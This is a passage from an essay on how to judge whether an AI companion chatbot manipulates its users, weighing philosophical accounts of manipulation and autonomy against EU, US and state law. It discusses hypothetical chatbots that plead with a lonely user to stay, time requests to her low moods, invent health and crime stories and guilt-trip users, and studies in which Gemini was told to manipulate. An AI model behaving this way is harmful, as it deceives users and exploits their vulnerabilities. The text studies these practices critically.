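Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In a 2019 explanation quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say such influence affects people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. To apply this definition, the tester finds out what Mara knew. Suppose the chatbot detects from her typing that she feels low, and only then suggests that she stay a little longer. If she doesn't know this and couldn't easily find out, the influence is hidden.

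The tester can establish this without any view about friendship or bedtimes, so the critic's argument is weak here. But the tester still has to decide how much Mara should know. Nobody notices every choice of words that warms them to a speaker, and if every unnoticed influence counted as manipulation, a doctor with a reassuring voice would be manipulating her patients.

A bigger problem is that this definition leaves out open pressure. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are usually open, and so is a chatbot's pleading whenever Mara says goodnight. Some philosophers reply that the influencer only has to hide his intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either. The tester could add a rule against open pressure, but he would then have to decide how much pleading is too much.

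### Induced mistakes

Noggle's own account, in his 2025 book *Manipulation*, is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The account covers open tactics as well as hidden ones. A trick leads someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Pressure leads someone to choose akratically, or against their own better judgement.

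The critic has little reason to object to counting two of these as mistakes. Owen's belief that his manager is having him followed is false, whatever anyone thinks about how he should live. And if Mara thinks at midnight that she ought to sleep but gives in to the chatbot's tenth plea, she has gone against her own judgement. Still, the tester can't assume that everyone who gives in has made a mistake. A man who agrees to see a dentist to stop his brother nagging may have reasonably decided that a quiet evening is worth it.

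Emotions are harder to judge. Suppose the retrained chatbot tells Mara that she has let her old friend Ana down, and Mara feels guilty and rings her. If Mara owed Ana a call, the guilt is fitting and the chatbot has reminded her of something true, but if she owed Ana nothing, it has guilt-tripped her. The tester can't tell which without a view about what friends owe each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point, that making someone feel guilty about something seriously immoral she wants to do may not be manipulation.

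A tester who decides that Mara's guilt was deserved is judging her duties to Ana rather than her own wellbeing, so strictly speaking he isn't being paternalistic. But he is still substituting his values for hers, and she may resent a stranger's opinion of her duties as much as his opinion of her wellbeing.

When the manipulator is human, the tester can sometimes judge the influence by the manipulator's own norms. In Noggle's 1996 version, an influencer manipulates someone by trying to make them fall short of standards the influencer accepts. A man who stirs up guilt he thinks is undeserved is manipulating by his own standards. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) argues that this approach doesn't work for algorithms that choose what people see on social media, because it is unclear whose intention lies behind a given choice. Anyone who judges the influence without considering the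 influencer's mind needs a fuller account of which influences are appropriate. The same seems true of Mara's chatbot, since the tester has to decide whether she should feel guilty if the chatbot has no opinion about it.

### Interference with reasons

Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her own reasons for acting, and that as a result she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The second possibility explains what was wrong with the chatbot's story about heart disease, even if Mara did need more sleep. She had good reasons to go to bed early but acted on one the chatbot had made up.

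To apply the first part, the tester has to know what reasons Mara has. Graff describes two views of what counts as a reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams holds that people have reason to do whatever they would want to do after deliberating rationally. Parfit thinks there are limits on what can be a reason that don't depend on what anyone would want.

If the tester follows Williams, he returns to the problem of the two informed Maras, who disagreed about the chatbot. If he follows Parfit, he may conclude that friendship gives Mara a reason to go out whether or not she cares about it, which is much like using an objective list. Graff stays neutral between the two views, but a tester who needs a verdict on Mara has to choose one. The critic is largely right about this version.

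The choice between the two views matters less when the chatbot has said something false. On either view, an invented crime wave gives Ruth no reason to support facial recognition because, as Graff puts it, what is false can't count in favour of anything.

### Carelessness

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation focuses on the influencer rather than the person influenced. Someone manipulates, on this account, when they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A company can be careless in this way even if nobody there meant to manipulate anyone. A tester would find out what the company trained the chatbot to do and whether it checked how the chatbot did it. If the company rewarded the chatbot for long conversations and never looked at what kept people talking, it was careless.

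This version requires the tester to make the fewest claims about Mara. He can fault the company without claiming that she made a mistake, felt the wrong emotion or spent her evenings badly. He needs a standard of care, but courts set such standards for builders and surgeons without judging how their clients live. The weakness is that a tester who looked only at the company's procedures could fault a careless company whose chatbot happened to mislead no one, or clear a chatbot that misled people in a way nobody had thought to check for.

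Graff also focuses on the company rather than the individual user. He holds that online influence is at least somewhat wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. We can show that a landlord exposed a tenant to a risk from asbestos without proving that it caused the tenant's cancer. Similarly, the tester could show that the chatbot endangered Mara's autonomy without proving that she had lost it. But the tester would still have to know what autonomy is.

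### Procedural and substantive accounts of autonomy

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt published an account of free will that philosophers often apply to autonomy. On this view, a desire is a person's own if it fits her higher-order desires, or meta-preferences, which are desires about what to want. A user who comes to want a chatbot's company and is glad to want it therefore counts as autonomous, even if the chatbot produced both desires.

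John Christman added a condition about a desire's history. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process, provided nothing was preventing her from reflecting on it. A tester could approximate this by showing users each month how their habits and opinions had changed and asking whether they minded. Asking monthly would reveal some objections that the tester would miss by waiting until the change was complete.

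Neither account restricts what a person may choose, so a hermit can be as autonomous as a socialite. Philosophers often call both accounts procedural for this reason, although Graff reserves the word for accounts like Christman's.

Defenders of substantive accounts, such as Natalie Stoljar, think that some choices can't be autonomous, however a person arrived at them. Selling oneself into slavery is a standard example. These accounts respond to a real difficulty, which Graff illustrates with Thomas Hill's "deferential wife". She willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because her upbringing taught her to. She may never have been lied to, and her desires may be fully consistent with one another.

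Marina Oshana's account is also usually classed as substantive, but it concerns a person's circumstances more than the content of her choices. Under this account, a person lacks autonomy if someone else can overrule her at any time, even if she accepts the arrangement.

A tester with a substantive account of autonomy could hold that nobody autonomously gives up her friends for a product. He would then fail the chatbot no matter how it had influenced Mara. This judges the content of her choice, as an objective list does, but it is harder for her to answer because the tester denies that she really chose. A tester with a list can admit that she chose how to spend her evenings and still say that she chose badly.

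Feinberg's soft paternalist may interfere when a choice is substantially non-voluntary. If the content of a choice is enough to show that it wasn't voluntary, he may interfere with any choice he finds bad enough, which could make hard paternalism look soft.

Sharma and colleagues found users who addressed Claude as "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions, though some of this was role-play. The two kinds of account could lead to different conclusions about these users. On many substantive accounts, sincere submission of this kind is a loss of autonomy in itself. Sharma and colleagues instead judge deference by what it leads to, noting that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority.

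Graff adds a condition that relies on the person's own plans. In his example, a woman plans to spend her evenings learning French. A social media platform shows her photos of her friends at parties until she feels insecure, then advertises a concert. Enjoying the concert is a genuine reason to go, and one evening hardly matters. But if this keeps happening, she spends her evenings acting on reasons that have little to do with her plans.

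In Mara's case, the tester could ask whether she decided to give up her wish for more close friends or lost sight of it. This is less intrusive than asking whether she ought to have friends, because the answer depends on her own commitments. But some people like to take each evening as it comes and may see no reason to make their lives coherent, so a test that looks for coherence would hold them to someone else's ideal.

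### Scoring authenticity

In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues tried to define authentic value judgements without deciding which values are good. They say that each person must discover her own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgements for hers risks disempowering her, even if the aim is to help her. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. Either judgement could be inauthentic, so the definition doesn't favour one side.

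Since transcripts seldom show what someone's values are, the researchers rated how far users handed their value judgements over to the AI. Conversations got the best rating if the AI helped the user clarify her own values and offered several perspectives, and the worst if the user systematically left moral judgement to the AI. This scale favours moral self-reliance. Someone who takes hard questions to a rabbi or an elder may authentically value guidance, and could get a poor rating for a conversation in which they sought it from a chatbot in the same spirit.

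The same ideal affected the program that graded Claude's replies in the artificial conversations. If the user had left a value judgement to Claude, the program counted a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal, a request for consent or a suggestion that the user consult her own values. Sharma and colleagues reviewed the grades and found that some replies had received different grades for no apparent reason. In other cases, the program graded identical advice differently only because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best".

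A phrase reminding a user that the decision is hers might encourage her to disagree. But a company could also train its chatbot to add the phrase to every reply and improve its score without changing its influence on users, so the test may be measuring polite wording. A tester could check whether the phrase has an effect by adding it to a random half of the replies and seeing whether users who receive it follow the advice less often or give more reasons of their own.

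This grader didn't rate the 1.5 million real conversations, so its errors don't affect those results. The researchers found no user in those conversations who had actually made an inauthentic value judgement, but they warn that they could have detected one only if the user had said something to reveal it.

### Counting tactics

Akbulut and colleagues avoided the question of authenticity by counting tactics. After consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, they chose the eight cues that seemed most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

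A tester can check a promise or a deadline against the facts, but needs norms to judge some other forms of influence, such as appeals to fear. For example, a chatbot may frighten a user by telling her about an innocent man who spent a night in a cell because a camera misidentified him, and her fear may be entirely reasonable.

The cues also didn't consistently predict who was influenced. In the policy studies, telling Gemini to manipulate produced more cues but no significant difference in outcomes. Appeals to guilt were associated with less change, and making people doubt their surroundings was associated with more. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The instructions did affect one measure of belief in finance and another in health, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies.

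The association between Gemini's appeals to guilt and less change in participants doesn't refute a criterion based on methods, even though one might expect tactics that undermine people's judgement to make them easier to persuade. Gemini may have used guilt mainly when participants were already resisting, so guilt could have had a small persuasive effect and still been associated with less change. A failed attempt is also still a process harm, just as an unconvincing lie is still a lie. But the results do mean that a tester can't treat the number of cues as the number of people whose autonomy a chatbot undermined.

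### Agreement about methods

A defender of autonomy-based criteria can answer that the critic wrongly treats all norms as equally disputed. Ruth and her neighbour may never agree about facial recognition, but both would object if a chatbot lied to them about it. A Catholic and an atheist with different ideas of a good life can both object to a concealed sales pitch.

People disagree about when a lie is justified. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would probably approve, but many would still think it better to find the bomb without manipulation if possible. A tester can rely on people's more limited agreement that lying and concealment need justification, without deciding every case in which they are justified.

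For methods that people dispute, the tester could ask each user in advance which ones the chatbot may use. Mara could allow it to remind her of her own plans but forbid it to plead with her. A man who is trying to stop drinking might let it make him feel guilty but not lie to him. The tester would then largely avoid having to decide when guilt is fitting, because he would only have to check whether the chatbot followed the user's rules.

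Mara can also answer this question more easily in January than one about her whole life in April. She can't know what three months with a chatbot would be like, but she knows what pleading and guilt feel like. The chatbot could still influence her to change the rules. If she later allows it to plead because it has persuaded her that pleading is a sign of affection, the tester has to decide which rules to apply. He could reduce this problem by letting users tighten their rules at once but making them wait a week, without the chatbot, before loosening them, though users might reasonably find the wait annoying.

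A tester can also find out whether a method depends on concealment without judging what is good for users. Suppose a chatbot suggests that users keep talking when their mood is low, and 40% of them stay. The tester then tells a random half of users about the timing. If only 15% of that half stay, while 40% of the others still do, most of the effect depended on users not knowing. He can report this whether he thinks the extra conversation helped or harmed them. If 40% stayed in both groups, he would learn less, because informed users may stay for good reasons or because they can't resist.

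### Welcome manipulation

The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that autonomy has little to do with why manipulation is wrong. In a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, she points out that a manipulator usually leaves the other person to make her own choice, and relies on her making it. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, since people manipulate and deceive each other constantly, often harmlessly and sometimes to good effect. Her most notable example is romantic love. A man who stages a chance meeting with a woman and hides how nervous he is may be doing something she would be sorry to have missed.

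Her first argument is less convincing for lies. Ruth made her own choice after hearing about the invented crime wave, but if she wanted safer streets, the lie made her less able to get them. It is reasonable to call this a loss of autonomy.

An autonomy-based criterion can itself be paternalistic. Suppose a user, Mara, enjoys a chatbot's flirting and knows that the company designed it to keep her talking. A tester who condemns the flirting to protect her autonomy is protecting it more strictly than she wants. Defenders can reply that manipulation isn't wrong if an autonomous person would consent to it. This is a good reply if Mara has consented, but otherwise the tester has to predict whether she would. That is still easier than predicting what kind of life she would consider good.

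A harder case is a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Suppose a chatbot manipulates her into sticking to her decision, for instance by exaggerating how ashamed her sister would be if she went back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case with a human manipulator, and suggests that the manipulation may be right on balance but still regrettable, because it would have been better to help her without it. A defender of the autonomy account can say that the manipulation briefly undermines her autonomy but supports it overall.

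This defence treats her resolution as more truly hers than her temptation. Most people would agree, but perhaps partly because going back would be bad for her. Suppose another woman resolves to leave a kind husband for a sect that forbids marriage, is tempted to go home, and a chatbot shames her into staying with the sect. The chatbot has also helped her keep her own resolution, but few people would say it supported her autonomy. A defender could answer that the sect had manipulated her into the resolution, but he would need evidence of manipulation that doesn't rest on his disapproval of sects.

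A tester who judges only the method can find that both chatbots manipulated their users without deciding which woman is better off. He needs a view of the women's interests only if he wants to excuse the first chatbot. A tester using an autonomy-based criterion can therefore often reach a finding without W, but a company or regulator may still use W when deciding how to respond.

### What the tester still has to decide

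How much the finding still depends on the tester's own values varies with what he counts as manipulation. Suppose he flags 100 of the chatbot's replies to Mara. Of these, 55 contain a false statement or conceal the chatbot's aim. Another 25 press her to stay after she has said she wants to sleep, or break another rule she has set. The other 20 use methods she never ruled out, and the tester objects only because he thinks the guilt or fear they aroused was undeserved.

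He needs facts to defend the first 55 and Mara's own words to defend the next 25, but the last 20 depend on his view of what people ought to feel. If he reports those 20 separately, Mara and the company can reject his view and still have to respond to the other 80. A shopping assistant might produce few such disputed replies, but a companion chatbot probably produces many more because so much of its influence works through emotion.

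## Legal standards of harm and the vulnerable consumer

A court has to decide whether the company broke the law, so it can't report disputed findings separately and leave readers to judge them, as a tester can. Legislators therefore set a standard in advance, and regulators and judges apply it to people they have mostly never met. The laws that might apply to Mara's chatbot differ in whether anyone has to prove harm and whose judgement counts.

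How these laws apply to Mara depends on what her chatbot does. Suppose it can tell from her typing when she feels low, and on those evenings it asks her to stay a little longer. The company hasn't told her that the chatbot does this.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a 2024 European Union law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 5 bans some practices outright, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes. To show that a company has broken the rule on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish four things:

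1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The rule thus combines a test of method with a test of harm. Because it counts harm to others, it could cover the false accusation against Owen's manager as well as what happened to Owen.

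The European Commission explained the four elements in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). On its reading, a technique can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, for instance when a system learns it from training on human feedback. Mara's company therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that it had only rewarded long conversations and that the chatbot had learned by itself which evenings she felt low.

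The third element requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the technique, which may differ from what would have happened without the chatbot. Mara now meets friends once a month, down from four times. If she would have met them twice a month with a version that never timed its requests by her mood, the technique caused her to lose one of those three meetings. She lost the other two because the chatbot was good company, which is not a manipulative technique.

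The fourth element needs a standard of interests. The Act's preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. In effect, W is a short objective list with a high threshold. Friendship isn't on the list, so losing it counts only if the loss damages someone's health or finances. Mara sees less of her friends, but her loneliness score has improved, so an authority would probably conclude that she has suffered no significant harm.

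Some of the Commission's examples are easy to accept. In one, a wellbeing chatbot leads users to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. Counting a heart attack as harm hardly imposes anyone's values on the user. In another, a companion app uses emotional cues to make people attached to it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which might end in suicide. The Commission bases its finding of harm on the possible suicide, so the example doesn't settle whether attachment alone would be harmful.

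In a third example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and they suffer some discomfort and stress while they quit. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. If people came to the chatbot to quit, it is serving their own aim. But by the same reasoning, a chatbot that did this to someone content to keep smoking would also be unlikely to cause significant harm, even though that person might be furious to learn of it. The invented story about heart disease was excused on similar grounds, because Mara slept longer.

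Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to find a manipulative technique. However, Paul Weiss's *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the authority must still find that the system distorts behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. The preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a specific social or economic situation. The Commission would also include temporary unemployment and heavy debt, but it excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, and leaves its exploitation to Article 5(1)(a).

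So Mara isn't vulnerable in the sense Article 5(1)(b) requires, although the chatbot is using her loneliness. The exclusion protects her from an official who would treat every lonely adult as unable to judge her own life, but it also leaves her without extra protection on the evenings when she most needs it. The guidelines aren't binding, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out, so the courts could draw the line elsewhere.

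### Consumer law without proof of harm

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers, whether or not they use AI. Under its general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive's definition of distortion is almost identical to the AI Act's: appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken. This definition does not require proof that the decision was bad for her.

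Suppose the company hides the price of its annual plan until the last screen, and Mara, tired of filling in forms, subscribes. The plan turns out to be good value and she is glad to have it. The AI Act's ban doesn't apply, because she suffered no significant harm. The directive can still apply if hiding the price led the average consumer to subscribe when they otherwise wouldn't have.

The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer is about to end and telling a consumer that the seller's job or livelihood is in danger unless she buys. A court applying the second item doesn't have to decide whether the consumer's guilt is deserved, as a tester who finds an appeal to guilt does, because legislators decided for everyone that sellers may not make this appeal. But the item doesn't cover a chatbot that tells Mara how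 lonely it will be when she logs off, since the chatbot doesn't mention anyone's livelihood.

The Commission already interprets "transactional decision" to include continuing to use a service, so deciding whether to log off counts as one. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed to write this interpretation into law. The directive doesn't cover voting, so it wouldn't apply to the chatbot that invented a crime wave to change Ruth's mind about facial recognition unless the chatbot was also selling something.

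This test contains almost no standard of interests. It relies instead on a hypothetical choice, much like those in informed-preference theories, but made by the average consumer rather than Mara. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) describes this consumer in the courts' usual phrase as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Under the directive's preamble, the test isn't statistical, and courts must use their own judgement to determine her typical reaction. A judge who has never used a companion chatbot may therefore have to decide how a sensible person would respond to a message from one asking her to stay.

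Under an average-consumer test, the practice is fair if the average consumer would have logged off regardless, even though it worked on Mara. If the average consumer would have stayed because of it, the practice is unfair, even though Mara gives the chatbot 9 out of 10. Her opinion is at most evidence of how other people might react.

### The average consumer's biases

Psychologists have found that even well-informed people make predictable mistakes, so an Italian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the average consumer makes them too. The case, *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), concerned a lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority thought borrowers might believe they had to take the insurance to get the loan, and it wanted the lender to leave seven days between the two contracts.

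In November 2024 the Court held that the average consumer can be subject to cognitive biases, including the tendency to choose differently when options are presented differently. But according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the case, it also held that a risk of bias doesn't necessarily mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour. Offering the loan and the insurance together was not always unfair. An authority that established it was unfair in a particular case could require a reasonable pause between the contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well.

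Under the judgment, a company can't argue that a sensible adult would have seen through its presentation merely because the legal standard is an observant consumer. An authority that claims a choice was distorted has to show that the bias actually mattered, not just that the presentation influenced the choice. That limit is useful, since Sugden's criticism of nudges suggests that some people have no preference that is free of presentation. The pause is a good remedy from an anti-paternalist's point of view, because a borrower who still wants the insurance after a week can buy it.

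The Court's compromise leaves national judges to decide how biased the average consumer is. Hinrichs and Paul De Hert note that scholars had eagerly awaited the case because many doubted that the average consumer was a suitable model, especially online.

### The vulnerable consumer

A court applying the directive uses a different benchmark, the reaction of an average member of a vulnerable group, if a practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. The group must be clearly identifiable, and its members must be particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity".

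A case can turn out differently depending on whether the court considers the average consumer or the average member of a vulnerable group. Suppose that requests timed to users' moods keep online 2% of ordinary users who would otherwise have logged off, but 30% of those with severe depression. A court might find that the requests distort the behaviour of the average user with severe depression but not that of the average consumer. It would still have to decide whether the company could have foreseen the difference, which a company that tracks its users' moods would find hard to deny.

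In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), Natali Helberger and co-authors argue that the law is wrong to treat such vulnerability as an exception. Unlike a shopkeeper, who arranges one shop for everyone, an online company can vary what each customer sees, observe what she does and test what works on her. It can also find the times when even a highly competent person is easy to persuade. They attribute vulnerability online more to this unequal relationship than to any defect in the consumer, so they consider everyone at least potentially vulnerable. In a related study for BEUC, a European consumer organisation, several of them proposed that traders should have to prove that their data-driven practices are fair.

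This describes Mara's situation better than a list of infirmities does. She may be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect on most evenings, but the chatbot's prompts to stay appear on the evenings when she is not.

Critics can object that calling people vulnerable licenses paternalism. The label usually gives others a reason to doubt a person's choices, and the philosophers Wendy Rogers, Catriona Mackenzie and Susan Dodds have warned that it can lead to unwarranted paternalism towards the people it is meant to protect. If everyone online is vulnerable, an official has a reason to doubt everyone's choices, and he can't easily explain why his own are exempt. The label may also no longer identify who needs the most protection. A man with dementia needs more than a tired surgeon does, and a law that puts both in one category could fail to provide it.

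Helberger and her co-authors have a good reply if the label only changes what companies must do. If the company has to stop timing its requests to Mara's mood, or prove that the practice is fair, Mara keeps her chatbot and loses only an influence she didn't know about. The reply is weaker if the label is used to justify removing something she knowingly likes, such as the chatbot's affectionate manner, because that would be the same kind of paternalism as a ban on making cigarettes.

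The Commission has proposed a compromise in the Digital Fairness Act, a draft regulation published on 11 November 2026 that would replace the 2005 directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), vulnerability could also result from "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Severe loneliness after a death in the family might qualify, although the AI Act guidelines seem to exclude it from Article 5(1)(b). Ordinary loneliness probably wouldn't qualify, so someone would have to decide when loneliness was grave enough.

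A company can protect someone in such circumstances only if it knows about them, which could give it a reason to watch its users more closely. The draft's rule on personalised prices is meant to avoid this. It would protect consumers whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be vulnerable, but wouldn't require the trader to process more personal data to identify them. A company that chose not to find out which consumers were vulnerable would therefore have fewer duties than one that did find out.

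### An off switch for simulated relationships

In May 2026 the European Parliament's research service noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, though general laws could apply to them (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). The Digital Fairness Act would add one rule aimed partly at such products. Article 17(1) would let adults switch off four kinds of feature that prolong use: uninterrupted playback, notifications unrelated to what the user has done, rewards for frequent use, and features that simulate interpersonal relations (Legal 500, *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons*, 2026).

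A company that failed to provide the switch would be acting unfairly whether or not this changed anyone's behaviour. As National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains, an authority would no longer have to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. Legislators would decide which features are suspect and leave each user to choose whether to keep them.

Some members of the European Parliament think this leaves too much to the user. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes the Belgian socialist Kathleen Van Brempt, who objects to an off switch hidden in the settings when these apps are designed to undermine personal choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly agrees to them. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes a similar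 complaint for the campaign group European Digital Rights.

Both sides are arguing about defaults. As with Sunstein's health plans, Mara's failure to turn the feature off in April is poor evidence that she wants it on. Asking for her consent at the start, in January, would at least let her answer before the chatbot had influenced her.

The change might make little difference for companion apps. Someone who downloads a video app may never have thought about autoplay, but most people download a companion app because they want a simulated relationship, and they would agree to it at once. A choice about particular tactics, such as requests timed to her mood, would be more useful to Mara. With a single switch for everything that simulates a relationship, she could stop those requests only by giving up the chatbot's jokes as well.

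The Commission's estimate of the benefits of the proposed measures depends on a view of how people should spend their time. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time. But someone who scrolls to unwind, such as a nurse after a night shift, might not consider that time lost.

None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, which takes around 17 months on average according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would then apply a year after entering into force. At that pace, Mara would get her switch around spring 2029.

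### The American unfairness test

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. Under a law Congress passed in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. They can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

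The test grew out of a dispute about paternalism. In the late 1970s the FTC considered restricting television advertising to children, and a *Washington Post* editorial accused it of trying to become a national nanny. In 1980 Congress curbed the FTC's powers, and the agency issued a policy statement that set out these conditions. It said it brought most unfairness cases to stop sellers from creating or taking advantage of obstacles to people's free decisions, "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions".

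The policy statement treats injury as mainly a matter of money, health and safety, and says that emotional effects are not ordinarily enough. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. If a companion app costs $15 a month and a hidden cancel button makes 100,000 people pay for two months they don't want, they lose $3 million in total. Mara's missed dinners have no dollar value, so the FTC would find it hard to show substantial injury even if she had come to regret them.

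The second condition leaves room for the consumer's own judgement. If Mara knew what the chatbot was doing and could easily log off, the FTC would normally let her decide how to spend her evenings. But she can't reasonably avoid an influence she doesn't know about. The condition therefore has something in common with soft paternalism.

How much the FTC's unfairness test protects consumers depends on what counts as an obstacle to their free choice. If an ordinary bias counts, consumers can't reasonably avoid much of what they later regret, and the FTC would be second-guessing their choices. Matthew Edwards's *The FTC and New Paternalism* (2008) connected the agency's work with the "new paternalism" of scholars who wanted to use behavioural economics to protect people from their own errors. If only a seller's tricks count, a company may exploit any weakness it didn't create, as Akerlof and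 Shiller's phishermen do. The FTC's wording covers taking advantage of an obstacle as well as creating one, but it doesn't settle whether feeling low in the evening is an obstacle.

The third condition requires the agency to weigh gains against losses. The FTC would have to decide how much the comfort that lonely users get from the chatbot counts against what others lose by it, much as the researcher must choose weights to combine a loneliness score with a count of friends. The agency makes this comparison for consumers as a whole, so if the practice harmed most users badly, it could stop the practice even if Mara was among the minority who benefited.

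The FTC can avoid much of this weighing if a company deceives people. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove injury separately. If the company falsely advertised that its chatbot never tries to keep people online, the FTC would have a much easier case than one based on Mara's friendships.

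In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, mentions a 67-page complaint to the FTC, but a complaint only asks the agency to act.

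### State laws on companion chatbots

California's legislators wrote rules for these products instead of waiting for someone to prove that one was unfair. Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue and, as Mills notes, don't have to wait for a regulator.

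The law rests on only two assumptions about users' interests, that people shouldn't mistake a program for a person and that suicide is a serious harm, and both are hard to dispute. An earlier draft would also have made operators take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use. The legislature dropped that provision, which would have required someone to decide when an adult was using a chatbot too much.

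New York's law imposes similar duties but requires the chatbot to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that it isn't human, whether they are adults or children. Mara already knows that her chatbot is a program. The reminder may annoy her, but it doesn't restrict her choice, and it doesn't stop requests timed to her mood. Such reminders are the least paternalistic of these measures, and studies of disclosure suggest they may also be the least effective.

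### A fourteen-year-old in Mara's place

Lily, another hypothetical user, is fourteen. She has the same chatbot as Mara, and the same figures for friends, loneliness and approval.

Her age changes most of the legal tests. Under the AI Act, an authority could apply the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. The Commission's guidelines warn that systems that simulate emotional responses can foster unhealthy attachment in children and distort their understanding of human relationships. The authority would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, but three lost meetings a month may do more damage to someone who is still learning how to make friends. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, if the company could have foreseen that teenagers were particularly susceptible, the court would ask how an average teenager would react. In the United States, the FTC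 could argue that a child can't reasonably avoid a harm that an adult could.

The Commission's other proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, would go further. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, contrasts this with the AI Act's ban, which applies only when its conditions on distorted behaviour and harm are met. Under Article 14, likely dependency would be enough. Lily might lose the chatbot's displays of affection even if no one had shown that they made her worse off, and her 9 out of 10 would not matter.

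Many people who would reject this rule for Mara will accept it for Lily, because fourteen-year-olds are still forming the values by which they will judge their lives. The rule also has to work for people much closer to adulthood. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. He also asks how a provider can distinguish dependency from the attachment that makes a companion comforting. He describes the grey area as cases where a chatbot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people.

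Providers would have to assess these risks before launch, probably with questionnaires like those in the companion-chatbot trials. Psychologists would then be deciding what the legislators' word "dependencies" means. Asking whether a chatbot pleads with users, or discourages a child from seeing friends, would rely less on psychologists' view of attachment.

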